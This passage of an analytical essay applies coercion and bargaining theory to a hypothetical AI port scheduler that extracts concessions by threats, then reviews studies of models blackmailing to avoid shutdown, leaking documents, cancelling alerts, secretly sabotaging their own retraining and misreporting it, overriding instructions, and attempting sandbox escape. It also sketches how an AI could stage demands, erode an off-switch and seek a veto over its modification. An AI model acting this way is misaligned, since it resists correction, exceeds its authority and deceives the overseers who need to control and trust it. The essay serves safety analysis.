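In Sechser's data, the target complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41 per cent. (Altman found only 13 cases in which a threat won territory, but Sechser counts all kinds of demands, including changes of policy and withdrawals of troops.) Surprisingly, challengers succeeded more often when they spent less on their military than the target (60 per cent) than when they spent more (36 per cent). Nuclear-armed states that threatened states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 6 of 33 cases.

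These are simple comparisons, and strong states may take on harder cases. But Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* offers a reason to expect the pattern. In his model of two consecutive disputes, the target worries about what its behaviour in the first will reveal in the second.

Suppose a coercer and its target dispute something worth 1, and the coercer would win a war half the time. A war would do 0.1 of damage to a tough target and 0.3 to a weak one, and the coercer can't tell which it is facing. If there will never be another dispute, a weak target will give up as much as 0.8, because a war would leave it with only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A tough target will give up at most 0.6.

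The two sides may also face a second dispute, which both value half as much as the first because it is later and may not happen. A weak target that gives up 0.8 in the first dispute has shown that it is weak, so the coercer will demand 0.8 again. If it fights instead, the coercer takes it for a tough target and demands only 0.6 next time. A weak target will therefore give up at most 0.7 in the first dispute. Giving up 0.7 leaves it with 0.3 now and half of 0.2 later, a total of 0.4. Fighting would also bring it 0.4, from 0.2 now and half of 0.4 later.

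The coercer can safely demand 0.6, which both kinds of target accept, or demand 0.7 and risk a war with a tough one. If it would lose 0.1 by fighting, it takes the risk whenever it thinks the target is more likely to be weak than tough. If it would lose only 0.02, it takes the risk even when it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the target is tough. Stronger states lose less in a war, so they make riskier demands and are refused more often, though they may still do better on average.

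Sechser illustrates this with Stalin's demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted islands, a naval base and a change in the border to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union attacked. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died, and Finland lost more territory than Stalin had demanded. Sechser (2010) argues in an earlier article, *Goliath's Curse*, that a coercer can overcome a target's concern for its reputation by demanding less or offering something in return. Strong states tend to underestimate that concern and therefore offer too little.

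*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) gives the central idea some statistical support. In a dataset of more than 200 threats, it finds that targets give in more readily when they don't expect future challenges. An H-Diplo/ISSF commentary on America's difficulty in coercing weak states lists the expectation of future challenges as one explanation, alongside Byman and Waxman's view that adversaries exploit American reluctance to kill civilians. Pride may also matter. *Coercion and Provocation* reviews cases in which threats seem to have made the target more determined, and proposes an explanation based on reputation and honour.

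An AI that could cause more disruption could therefore make worse threats, but it would find it harder to persuade anyone that its current demand was the last. Sechser's model also suggests a way round this. If the AI asks only for what even a tough target would give up, every target accepts, so the managers' acceptance doesn't reveal how tough they are. The AI doesn't learn how far it can push them, but it gets its concession and can ask again. The odds of winning a war are the same in both of Sechser's disputes, so the model includes the damage that conceding does to a target's reputation but not the damage to its strength.

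### Whether yielding invites more

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, traces the modern case against appeasement back to a puzzle about a chain of shops. The chain has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can respond with a price war, but it would lose less by sharing the market. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that threatening a price war would not deter the rivals. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. A price war in the second-to-last town would therefore not deter the last rival, so the chain shares the market there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town.

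Real chains do fight, and two 1982 papers, one by Kreps and Wilson and the other by Milgrom and Roberts, explained why. Rivals think the chain may enjoy price wars. Even a small doubt can make an ordinary chain fight early on, so that later rivals mistake it for one that enjoys them. If it shared even one town, rivals would learn that it doesn't, and it would face them everywhere.

Treisman objects that fighting uses up resources. His model has a defender and two challengers, who decide in turn whether to keep paying what the defender asks. Suppose the payment is 1.5 and a fight costs 1. A strong defender recovers the full 1.5 in its first fight but only half of it in a second, because the first fight weakens it. If it fights the first challenger, it gains 0.5 overall. The second challenger then refuses to pay too, because it can see that another fight would cost the defender 1 and recover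 only 0.75. If the defender doesn't fight the first challenger, it keeps its full strength, the second challenger pays, and the defender gains 1.5.

Yielding to the first challenger works if the second thinks the defender is at least 60 per cent likely to be strong. Even a strong defender yields to the first challenger, so yielding isn't a sign of weakness, and a weak defender can safely do the same. Treisman thinks that selective concessions slowed the break-up of the British Empire, and that Spain under Philip IV hastened its own decline by fighting for its reputation regardless of the cost. These two cases illustrate his argument but can't show how often yielding works.

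Port managers who face a single AI may have no other challenger to save their strength for. Treisman's argument would fit better if the same small team also had to deal with criminal hackers and a strike that month. Even then, the first challenger in his model keeps its 1.5 and never comes back stronger, so this argument too is about one-off concessions. Treisman adds that yielding is never rational when the challenger means to destroy the defender in a single round.

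In *When to Appease and When to Punish*, Levine and Ohanian (2024) go further, arguing that yielding can be a sign of strength. They consider one challenger, who may make a small attack and then a larger one. Some challengers will make the small attack whatever the defender does, and some of those will then stop of their own accord. The rest are opportunists, who attack only if they benefit from it. The defender announces its punishments in advance and loses something if it goes back on them.

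Suppose one challenger in ten will make the small attack regardless of the threat, and half of those will then stop. To keep the opportunists out, the defender has to threaten a punishment that would cancel what they would gain from both attacks. This deters them equally well whether it would come after the small attack or the large one, but the defender would have to carry it out one time in ten if it punished every small attack, and only one time in twenty if it waited for the large one. So a firmly committed defender does best to let the small attack pass, and the opportunists still don't attack at all because they know what would come later.

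If the defender can easily abandon its commitment to punish the next step, the result can reverse. Weak defenders abandon it, and strong ones punish the small attack at once to show that they haven't. Opportunists then make small attacks to find out which kind of defender they face, and a defender that yields can expect the larger attack. In this model, whether yielding invites further attacks depends largely on how hard the commitment is to abandon.

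Levine and Ohanian's example of a challenger that stopped is Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974, met little response, and didn't try to take the Greek part of the island in the next 49 years. They count Hitler among the challengers that didn't stop. They infer each challenger's type from what it did afterwards, so the cases don't test the theory. Their model also assumes that a successful small attack doesn't make the large one easier, but the loss of the Czechoslovak forts in 1938 did. Managers would be following Levine and Ohanian's advice if they overlooked one stray account but had a firm rule that a second would mean replacing the AI. The advice would be bad if the AI used the first account to make itself harder to replace.

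### What happened after people paid

Kidnapping provides some of the best data on whether giving in to a threat leads to more threats. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. They estimated how the number of kidnappings changed over time, using a model that allows for sudden changes in the underlying rate. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 per cent.

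New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* seems to point the other way, finding no sign that kidnappers take a disproportionate number of hostages from countries that pay ransoms. Refusing to pay also appears to lead to more hostage deaths. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten of their hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found that 43 per cent of American hostages since 2001 had died, were still captive or were unaccounted for.

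Both findings could be true. If kidnappers take whichever foreigner they can reach, one government's ransom encourages them to kidnap people of every nationality, so comparing nationalities won't reveal the effect. A study of changes over time can detect it, but may also pick up the effects of other changes in the same years, such as a war that put more foreigners within reach.

Most ransoms are one-off concessions, so neither study is much evidence about positional ones. A ransom that pays for weapons is an exception, but New America estimates that ransoms made up no more than 4 per cent of the income of the jihadist group ISIS in 2014. Releasing prisoners is closer to a positional concession, because the prisoners can fight again.

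Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many gangs that use it also copy the files and threaten to publish them. A victim who gets the files unlocked can repair the weakness that let the gang in, but paying for silence doesn't stop the gang from keeping its copy. When Britain's National Crime Agency took control of the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, it found data belonging to victims who had paid. PowerSchool, an American company that sells software to schools, paid after a breach in December 2024, and the following May someone used the stolen data to try to extort money from school districts. These cases don't show how often payment leads to a second demand, but they do show that a threat can be repeated after payment when the victim can't take back what the coercer holds. An AI that had copied the port's customer records could make this kind of threat.

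Laboratory games test how people respond to repeated extortion under more controlled conditions. In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had people play many rounds against a computer program. Both players do well if both cooperate, but in any single round each does better by cheating. Extortionate programs cooperated just often enough that a person gained by cooperating more, while the program gained more still. These programs outscored every person they played but earned less than generous programs did, because people refused to cooperate fully, even though refusing reduced what they earned themselves.

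Wang and colleagues (2016) found in *Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Perhaps people see less point in punishing a machine for being unfair. If so, port managers might accept terms from an AI that they would refuse from a person. But every round of these games starts from the same position, so a program that has won fifty rounds can't use its winnings to get better terms in the next one.

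## How access and authority would add to an AI's leverage

Unlike the programs in those games, an AI that won a concession from a port could use it in the next round. How much it helped would depend on what the AI had won and how easily people could take it back. A concession can let the AI do more damage or leave people with fewer ways to respond. But an account that people can delete in an afternoon is of little use in a confrontation that lasts a week.

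The table compares six things an AI might ask for. The entries are judgments about a system like the port scheduler, not measurements.

| Concession | What it adds to the AI's power to disrupt | What it takes from people's power to resist | How easily people can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Little until the AI spends it | Little, unless it buys services people can't cut off | They can stop paying, but can't recover what the AI has spent |
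| Computing power | Faster work and more copies | A shutdown may miss copies running elsewhere | Easily on their own machines, with difficulty on anyone else's |
| Wider system permissions | A lot, at once | Some, if the AI can lock people out | In minutes, unless the AI has made itself other ways in |
| Sole operation of a service | A stoppage becomes total | A lot, because no substitute is left | Over months or years |
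| Freedom from review | Nothing directly | They notice trouble late | At once for future actions, never for past ones |
| A say over its own modification | Nothing directly | They may lose retraining and the off-switch | Perhaps only if the AI agrees |

Of these, money is the most likely to be a one-off concession, and there is a case for giving AIs some. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law, people and advanced AIs would each do best to permanently disable the other, even though the conflict would be very damaging. Rights to own property and make contracts could change this, because an AI that expected years of profitable trade would lose that trade by attacking. They set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people. So a scheduler with savings might be less dangerous than one with nothing to lose, at least until it spent the savings on computers that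 the ports couldn't switch off.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* similarly argues that developers who needlessly refuse an AI small favours turn a cooperative relationship into a hostile one. Its proposal to grant such favours holds only while nobody has caught the AI behaving dangerously, so it wouldn't cover favours won by threats. It also depends on which favours count as small, since an administrator's account takes a minute to create but is one of the most useful things the scheduler could get.

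The effect of computing power is harder to predict. Goldstein cites research in which each tenfold increase in data or computing power improved a language model's accuracy by a predictable amount. He also cites research in which new abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. Whoever grants an AI more computing power can therefore estimate how much more accurate it will become, but perhaps not what it will be able to do.

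When an AI becomes the only operator of a service it already runs, it gains no new access, but the port loses its substitute for the AI. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people keep an ability only by using it, and that organisations have to maintain their staff's abilities as actively as their systems' performance. A dispatcher who hasn't set the order of ships for two years may no longer be able to take over from the AI.

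Managers can easily agree to stop reviewing an AI's work because review gets in the way of that work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the more of a process people automate, the less they can monitor it without losing the autonomy they wanted. Managers who stop reviewing may feel that they are giving up very little, which is sometimes true.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and can ask permission before it acts. Partway through each session, one of its requests was a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic sells both the agent and the check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so people may do better in real work. Still,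 a port that replaced its dispatcher's approval with an automated check might resist the AI better, as long as the port controlled the check. The port would make a positional concession if it had no check, or one that the AI could alter.

The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after they had answered 50 or more requests. A long run of harmless requests seems to make people worse at spotting a harmful one. In ordinary use, people reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. This may be because people think harder about a plan than about any single step in it, a habit that salami tactics rely on, but the plans may also be worse than the requests.

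If people gave the AI a say over its own modification, they would have to change the AI to take that say back, and the AI could refuse the change. This is the only concession in the table that the AI could use to prevent the concession's own reversal. People could still cut the AI's power, if the concession left them that option.

### Bargains that themselves shift power

Goldstein argues that a deal over self-improvement or an off-switch would itself shift power between people and an AI. He expects an AI to care about both, whatever its other goals. A scheduler that only wanted ships to unload quickly could get them unloaded faster if it were more capable, and couldn't help unload them at all if someone switched it off.

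In Goldstein's off-switch example, people ask the AI to accept an off switch. At the ports, the AI would be asking people to give up a switch they already have. The shift in power is equally large in both cases, but people are in an easier position at the ports because they keep the switch by doing nothing.

Managers could also weaken an off-switch through a series of small concessions. They might agree to warn the AI ten minutes before a shutdown, so that it can finish berthing a ship. Later they might agree to require a second signature, and later still to give a week's notice. Each concession has a reasonable operational purpose, but the last gives the AI a week to respond to a planned shutdown.

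Self-improvement is harder to divide. People can ration the computing time an AI spends on retraining itself, but not the abilities it gains, which sometimes appear suddenly. Permission to retrain on a month of port data might change nothing, or it might matter as much as the Czechoslovak forts, and neither side could know which beforehand. Sudden shifts are the ones that can cause a fight in Fearon's model, so Goldstein's expectation that compromise will be unusually hard seems better founded for self-improvement than for off-switches. He adds, following the political scientist Jack Levy, that a fast shift is especially dangerous because the declining side has less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach an agreement.

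An AI would have most reason to demand a veto over its own modification where oversight works well, since it would have little to gain from bargaining over an off-switch that nobody would press. Mohseni proves a similar result for people who value being able to correct an AI. The more likely they are to correct it, the more the AI has to care about people before it will let them keep that ability.

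### How much leverage people need

Mohseni's main model is one way to add up concessions. Mohseni treats all people as one party and all AIs as another, and asks when the two can reach a deal that leaves people better off than they were before AI. In the basic version, the AI doesn't care about people, so it gives them only what it has to.

People and the AI divide one unit of resources, and people get a share x. If they agree, the AI uses the remaining 1 − x at full productivity. If they don't, it keeps everything but works at only a fraction θ of full productivity, because it has lost human labour, institutions and infrastructure. θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing alone to 1 if it doesn't need people at all. People can also inflict a loss of γ on the AI, as a fraction of its output with all the resources at full productivity.

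The AI's disagreement outcome is thus θ − γ, and it accepts a deal only if 1 − x is greater than that. Let x_h be the share that would make people exactly as well off as before AI. A deal that leaves them better off is possible only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

The right-hand side is the most the AI would give up to avoid a breakdown. Part of it, 1 − θ, comes from the AI's need for people, and the rest, γ, comes from the harm people could do to it.

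Suppose people need half the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. At θ = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, so a good deal exists, provided people don't need more than 0.8 to go on supplying what the AI needs. Now suppose a series of concessions gives the AI its own data centres and repair robots, which raises θ to 0.7, and a veto over its retraining, which cuts γ to 0.05. The limit falls to 1 − 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.35. The two sides might still reach a deal, but any deal the AI would accept would leave people worse off than before AI.

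Small concessions can produce the same result. If γ stays at 0.1, each slice that raises θ by 0.02 lowers the limit by 0.02. A good deal is still available after fourteen slices, but the fifteenth, which is no larger than the others, lowers the limit to 0.5 and leaves no good deal available.

The needed share can fall as well. Mohseni calculates it as one divided by the factor by which AI has multiplied the productivity of the resources people hold. A needed share of 0.5 means that AI has doubled this productivity. If AI tripled it, people would need only 0.33, and a good deal could exist even at a limit of 0.35. A very useful AI can therefore become quite independent before people are bound to lose by it. Competition between AIs for people's cooperation would help only to a limited extent, since it would raise people's share no higher than 1 − θ, which is 0.3 after the concessions.

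Most of what an AI could gain at a port would barely change θ. A scheduler with every password in the harbour would still need electricity, spare parts and crane crews. The passwords would mainly increase what people would lose in a breakdown, which Mohseni calls δ. Although δ doesn't appear in the condition above, it still matters because people may not get a good deal even when one exists.

Suppose δ changes while θ stays at 0.3 and the needed share stays at 0.5, and the AI has all the bargaining power. The AI then gives people only enough to match what they would have after a breakdown, or the minimum share that keeps them working, here 0.2, whichever is more. If people would lose a fifth of their pre-AI payoff in a breakdown, the AI has to give them a share of about 0.35. If wider permissions raise that loss to half, it gives them 0.2, even though it needs them as much as before.

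An AI can gain a lot of leverage without becoming independent. Money and computing power could reduce its need for people, while system permissions and sole operation of a service would make people need it more. Freedom from review and a veto over modification would mostly reduce γ, because people can't penalise what they don't notice or aren't allowed to change. I inferred these groupings from the model, and nobody has measured θ, γ or δ for a real system.

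### Four demands at the port

There seems to be no published model of an AI that makes a series of threats. Mohseni's model covers at most two periods, and Fearon's follows a long series of demands, but between states. The tests proposed in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) come somewhat closer. They include one-off extortion and a scenario in which one AI deceives another into widening its permissions by stages, but they are designed to test behaviour, not to model how one gain changes the next bargain. Anyone arguing that the process would work therefore has to assemble the argument from parts. The following version does that for the port, with invented numbers.

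Suppose the managers believe each threat and weigh the loss from granting the demand against the loss from cutting the AI off. At first they would lose only 4 by cutting it off, because the dispatcher and the old scheduling program could take over within days.

| The AI's demand | Loss from granting it | Loss from cutting the AI off instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder ships without approval | 1 | 4 |
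| An administrator's account on the truck-booking system | 2 | 5 |
| Removal of the old scheduling program | 3 | 8 |
| A veto over changes to itself | 15 | 20 |

Managers who consider only the current demand grant all four to avoid a confrontation. They lose 21, but would have lost 4 if they had confronted the AI at the start. The AI couldn't have demanded the veto first, because the managers would have cut it off rather than lose 15.

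Managers who look ahead would refuse the third demand, which is to give up the old program. Without that program, they would lose 20 by cutting the AI off, so they would then have to grant the veto. They would therefore lose 3 + 15 = 18 by giving up the program, but only 8 by cutting the AI off now. An AI that would rather go on running can predict the refusal and doesn't make the demand. The first two concessions still go through, because the managers lose 3 by making both, which is less than 4.

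The AI might try to get around this by splitting the third demand into smaller ones. It could ask the port to stop updating the old program, then to stop training people on it. But these managers would refuse any piece that raised their loss from a shutdown above 15, because the veto would follow. The AI would have to split its demand for the veto too, perhaps by asking first to see proposed changes and then to delay them. With small enough pieces, the case becomes Fearon's, and how far the managers concede depends on how quickly the AI's strength grows as it gains more.

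The sequence could also stall for more ordinary reasons, most likely at the first demand. A scheduler that threatens its operators has revealed a serious fault, and they can still get rid of it for 4. Even managers who plan to stop after two concessions save only 1 by making them. If they suspect the AI plans to make more demands, they should probably replace it at once.

When the AI makes its second demand, the managers may have no right to grant it, because the truck-booking system might belong to another company. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* lists this problem, and a comment on it adds that a technology company can't negotiate for its government, let alone for humanity. If the AI has to wait for several companies and a regulator to agree, they have time to share what they know.

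The fourth demand has the same problem. If a supplier trains the scheduler, the port's managers can't promise that nobody will retrain it, so the AI would need leverage over the supplier. The veto is also hard to pass off as routine. Faster unloading is a good reason for letting the scheduler skip the dispatcher's approval, but not for letting it block its own repair.

### Whether the AI would need threats at all

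A patient AI might do better to make no threats. Companies already give AI systems access and authority because it saves them time and money, and a threat would make them more cautious.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition alone could permanently end people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if AIs make no coordinated attempt to gain power. AIs will eventually make many business decisions faster and better than people do, so a company that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind those that don't. Companies and workers will also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement harder to avoid. The port could lose its ability to schedule ships by hand this way, even if the AI never asked for anything.

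An AI could gain power without trying to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI that manages a company's supply chain. It might gather resources and keep its options open simply because this helps it do the job well.

Recent surveys suggest that the handover of authority to AI is well under way. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only 49 per cent could see and audit everything an agent did. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on another survey, in which more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. Companies often mean to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but an executive at the security firm Illumio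 told Zorz that they rarely do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at what users of Claude Code did, rather than what they said they did in surveys. New users let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which isn't the same as giving up control. On Anthropic's wider service for developers, only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. About half of the agents' actions were in software engineering, where undoing a mistake is often easier than it would be at a port.

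*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible if the agent really is reliable, but an AI that wanted more authority could also gain it by doing good work until developers relaxed the requirements.

Companies can also take back authority they have delegated to AI. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports on two surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. Such a steep drop in one month may partly reflect who happened to answer, but delegation doesn't seem to move only towards more autonomy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026)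 makes a related criticism of gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that they assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence.

The objection seems right for the first three items at the port. Managers might well let the AI reorder ships, give it the booking account and retire the old program because each step saves money, and an AI that threatened them would only draw attention to itself. But companies gain little from an AI that can refuse correction, so an AI that wanted the veto might have to threaten them to get it.

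The two routes can therefore combine. If the managers make the first three changes to save money, their loss from cutting the AI off still rises from 4 to 20. Managers who would have refused the third change as a demand may accept it as a saving, because they don't know they are bargaining. Goldstein expects many people to keep assuming that AIs will always be docile, and so to overlook the possibility of bargaining with one. The AI would then need only one threat, and by the time it alarmed anyone, the managers would already stand to lose a lot by resisting.

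*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar path inside an AI company. An AI that automates the company's research gains access to computing power, data centres, other agents and its own successors, and becomes entrenched in work the company relies on. It could eventually use that position to take control of the company covertly. The AI doesn't need to make threats in that scenario, but if it couldn't take control in secret, its access and the company's reliance on it would give it many ways to threaten the company.

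If an AI combined the two routes, it would probably behave well for years before making its first demand. The port's managers could then learn little from a clean record about how much leverage they had handed over. They would learn more by switching the scheduler off for a day and seeing how many ships they could unload.

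## What current AI systems do when they can threaten or take access

Nobody seems to have tested an AI that could make one demand after another and use each gain to back the next, but researchers have tested parts of the process. They have given models a secret they could threaten to reveal, had them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and left gaps in test environments to see whether the models would exploit them. In a few cases, AI agents have also put pressure on real people.

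### A threat made to avoid replacement

In the best-known tests, from June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 language models from several companies in simulated offices. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the set-up. Each model handled email for a fictional company, usually with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. The model read emails showing that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it with a new AI, and that he was having an affair.

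The leading models usually wrote to Kyle and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Across five models from five companies, the blackmail rate ranged from 79 per cent to 96 per cent, and Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate.

When the researchers removed the threat of replacement, no model tried blackmail. Removing the goal conflict made much less difference. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle after he said the new AI would have the same priorities, and wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't verify this.

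However, a conflict of goals was enough to lead models to leak confidential documents. In a second experiment, the researchers assured the models that they wouldn't be replaced. A supposed competitor then asked for confidential plans that would serve the model's goal but not its employer's. All 16 models leaked documents at least occasionally. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 4 per cent of the time, and several others nearly always.

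In a third experiment, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. On average, the models cancelled it about 60 per cent of the time. Bargaining with Kyle was unnecessary because his death would prevent the shutdown.

The main criticism is that the researchers left the models few other options. In some versions of the blackmail scenario, the emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib accepts that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first, but replies that companies replace their AI models all the time. They do, but few AIs facing replacement also know a secret about the person responsible. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. The rates therefore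 measure what models did when they had few other options, and are a poor guide to how often an office AI would blackmail anyone.

Each model also made a single threat, to keep a position it already had. In Schelling's terms this was closer to deterrence, since Kyle could comply by leaving the AI alone. A demand for a new account would be compellence. If Kyle had given in, the AI would still have known his secret, but the experiments counted attempts at blackmail and did not test whether the AI would make further demands after succeeding.

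### What training changed

Newer Claude models no longer fail these tests. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's evaluation of this kind of misbehaviour.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic trained Claude to stop blackmailing people in tests. The researchers think the Claude 4 models did this mainly because of a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, but in the tests the models acted on their own with software tools. Without relevant training, they seem to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude.

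The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar scenarios in which an AI resisted the temptation to misbehave, but this cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also discussed its ethics and values cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them cut it to about 1 per cent.

A very different set of examples, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In another experiment, the researchers cut a model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training it on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

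A score of zero is weaker evidence of good behaviour in models trained on scenarios much like those in the test, as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it elsewhere.

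It is unclear whether the better training would carry over to salami tactics. Threatening to expose an affair is plainly wrong, and a model that has learned to reason about ethics should recognise that. But if an AI port scheduler tells managers that cargo will run late unless they relax an approval rule, it could be making a threat or honestly warning them about a slow procedure. It is a threat if the scheduler would cause the delay itself, but a model that had convinced itself the demand was justified might obscure that fact in its own reasoning as well as in what it tells the managers.

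### Bargaining over many rounds

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is probably the closest thing to a test of repeated threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they meant to do and chose what they would actually do without seeing the other's choice.

The three models had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of these were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. All three models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

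On average, the models did what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time. Claude kept its word 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but once the crisis turned nuclear it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Payne thinks Claude was building trust deliberately. If an AI like this promised port managers that it would make no more demands, its record of keeping small promises would mislead them.

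For 18 turns of one game, GPT-5.2 bluffed in the opposite direction, acting with more restraint than its announcements suggested. Gemini predicted from this pattern that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces on the last turn. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated it to all-out war. A model that hasn't carried out its past threats may therefore still carry out the next one.

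Deadlines seem to have made a great difference to how GPT-5.2 played. It held back and lost every game without a deadline, but escalated sharply and won three-quarters of the games that had one. Schelling found that slow pressure lacks a moment for resistance, which a deadline supplies. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

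An AI can gain nothing by threats if nobody ever concedes, but the models still gained and lost territory through their own actions rather than through concessions. Both players were AIs, and human port managers would probably be more willing to concede. The finding applies more directly to a port that lets one AI respond to another's demands. The defending AI might refuse every small demand and bring on a stoppage that human managers would have conceded something to avoid.

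Payne also asked the models to play heads of state, one of whom was inclined to take risks, in a contest with a winner. A model can play a ruthless leader without being ruthless towards its own operators. In an earlier tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros, models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it did them great harm. How an AI bargains may therefore depend a good deal on which company made it. Neither set of games gave a model new access or authority over the people running it.

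### Access taken without a threat

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail experiments, describes a case in which a model weighed acting openly against acting in secret.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional AI project. The team planned to retrain a model in a way that would remove the model's internal representations of introspection, and Gemini had objected twice. The project lead then restricted Gemini's right to post in the channel where the team made decisions, and said the matter was closed.

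Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the retraining openly, the team would notice and restart it. So it planted a file of zeros where the training program would pick it up instead of the approved data. The program ran for three hours and appeared to work normally, but the retraining had no effect. Gemini reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file.

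Gemini had lost some authority and used the access it still had to get its way. Secrecy also met one of Maass's conditions, because people couldn't reverse a change they didn't know about.

Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario, secretly in 11 of them. Among the other eleven models tested, only Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted secretly, and only once. All eleven of these models interfered openly in at least two runs, for example by pausing the training and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of its 20 runs. These rates shouldn't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while trying it on a few models, including this version of Gemini.

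People might approve of some of these interventions. In another scenario, a fictional company founder hid from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported this to a lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to take no further action. It is easy to forgive an AI that exceeds its authority for a good reason, and doing so could set a precedent.

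*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a November 2026 test that put Claude models in a deliberately weakened test environment with something useful outside it. Recent models tried to get it in a fifth to a third of cases. They were trying to finish routine jobs, so this is evidence that they will sometimes take access, but not that they want to accumulate it.

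Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models accidentally gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

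### Pressure on real people

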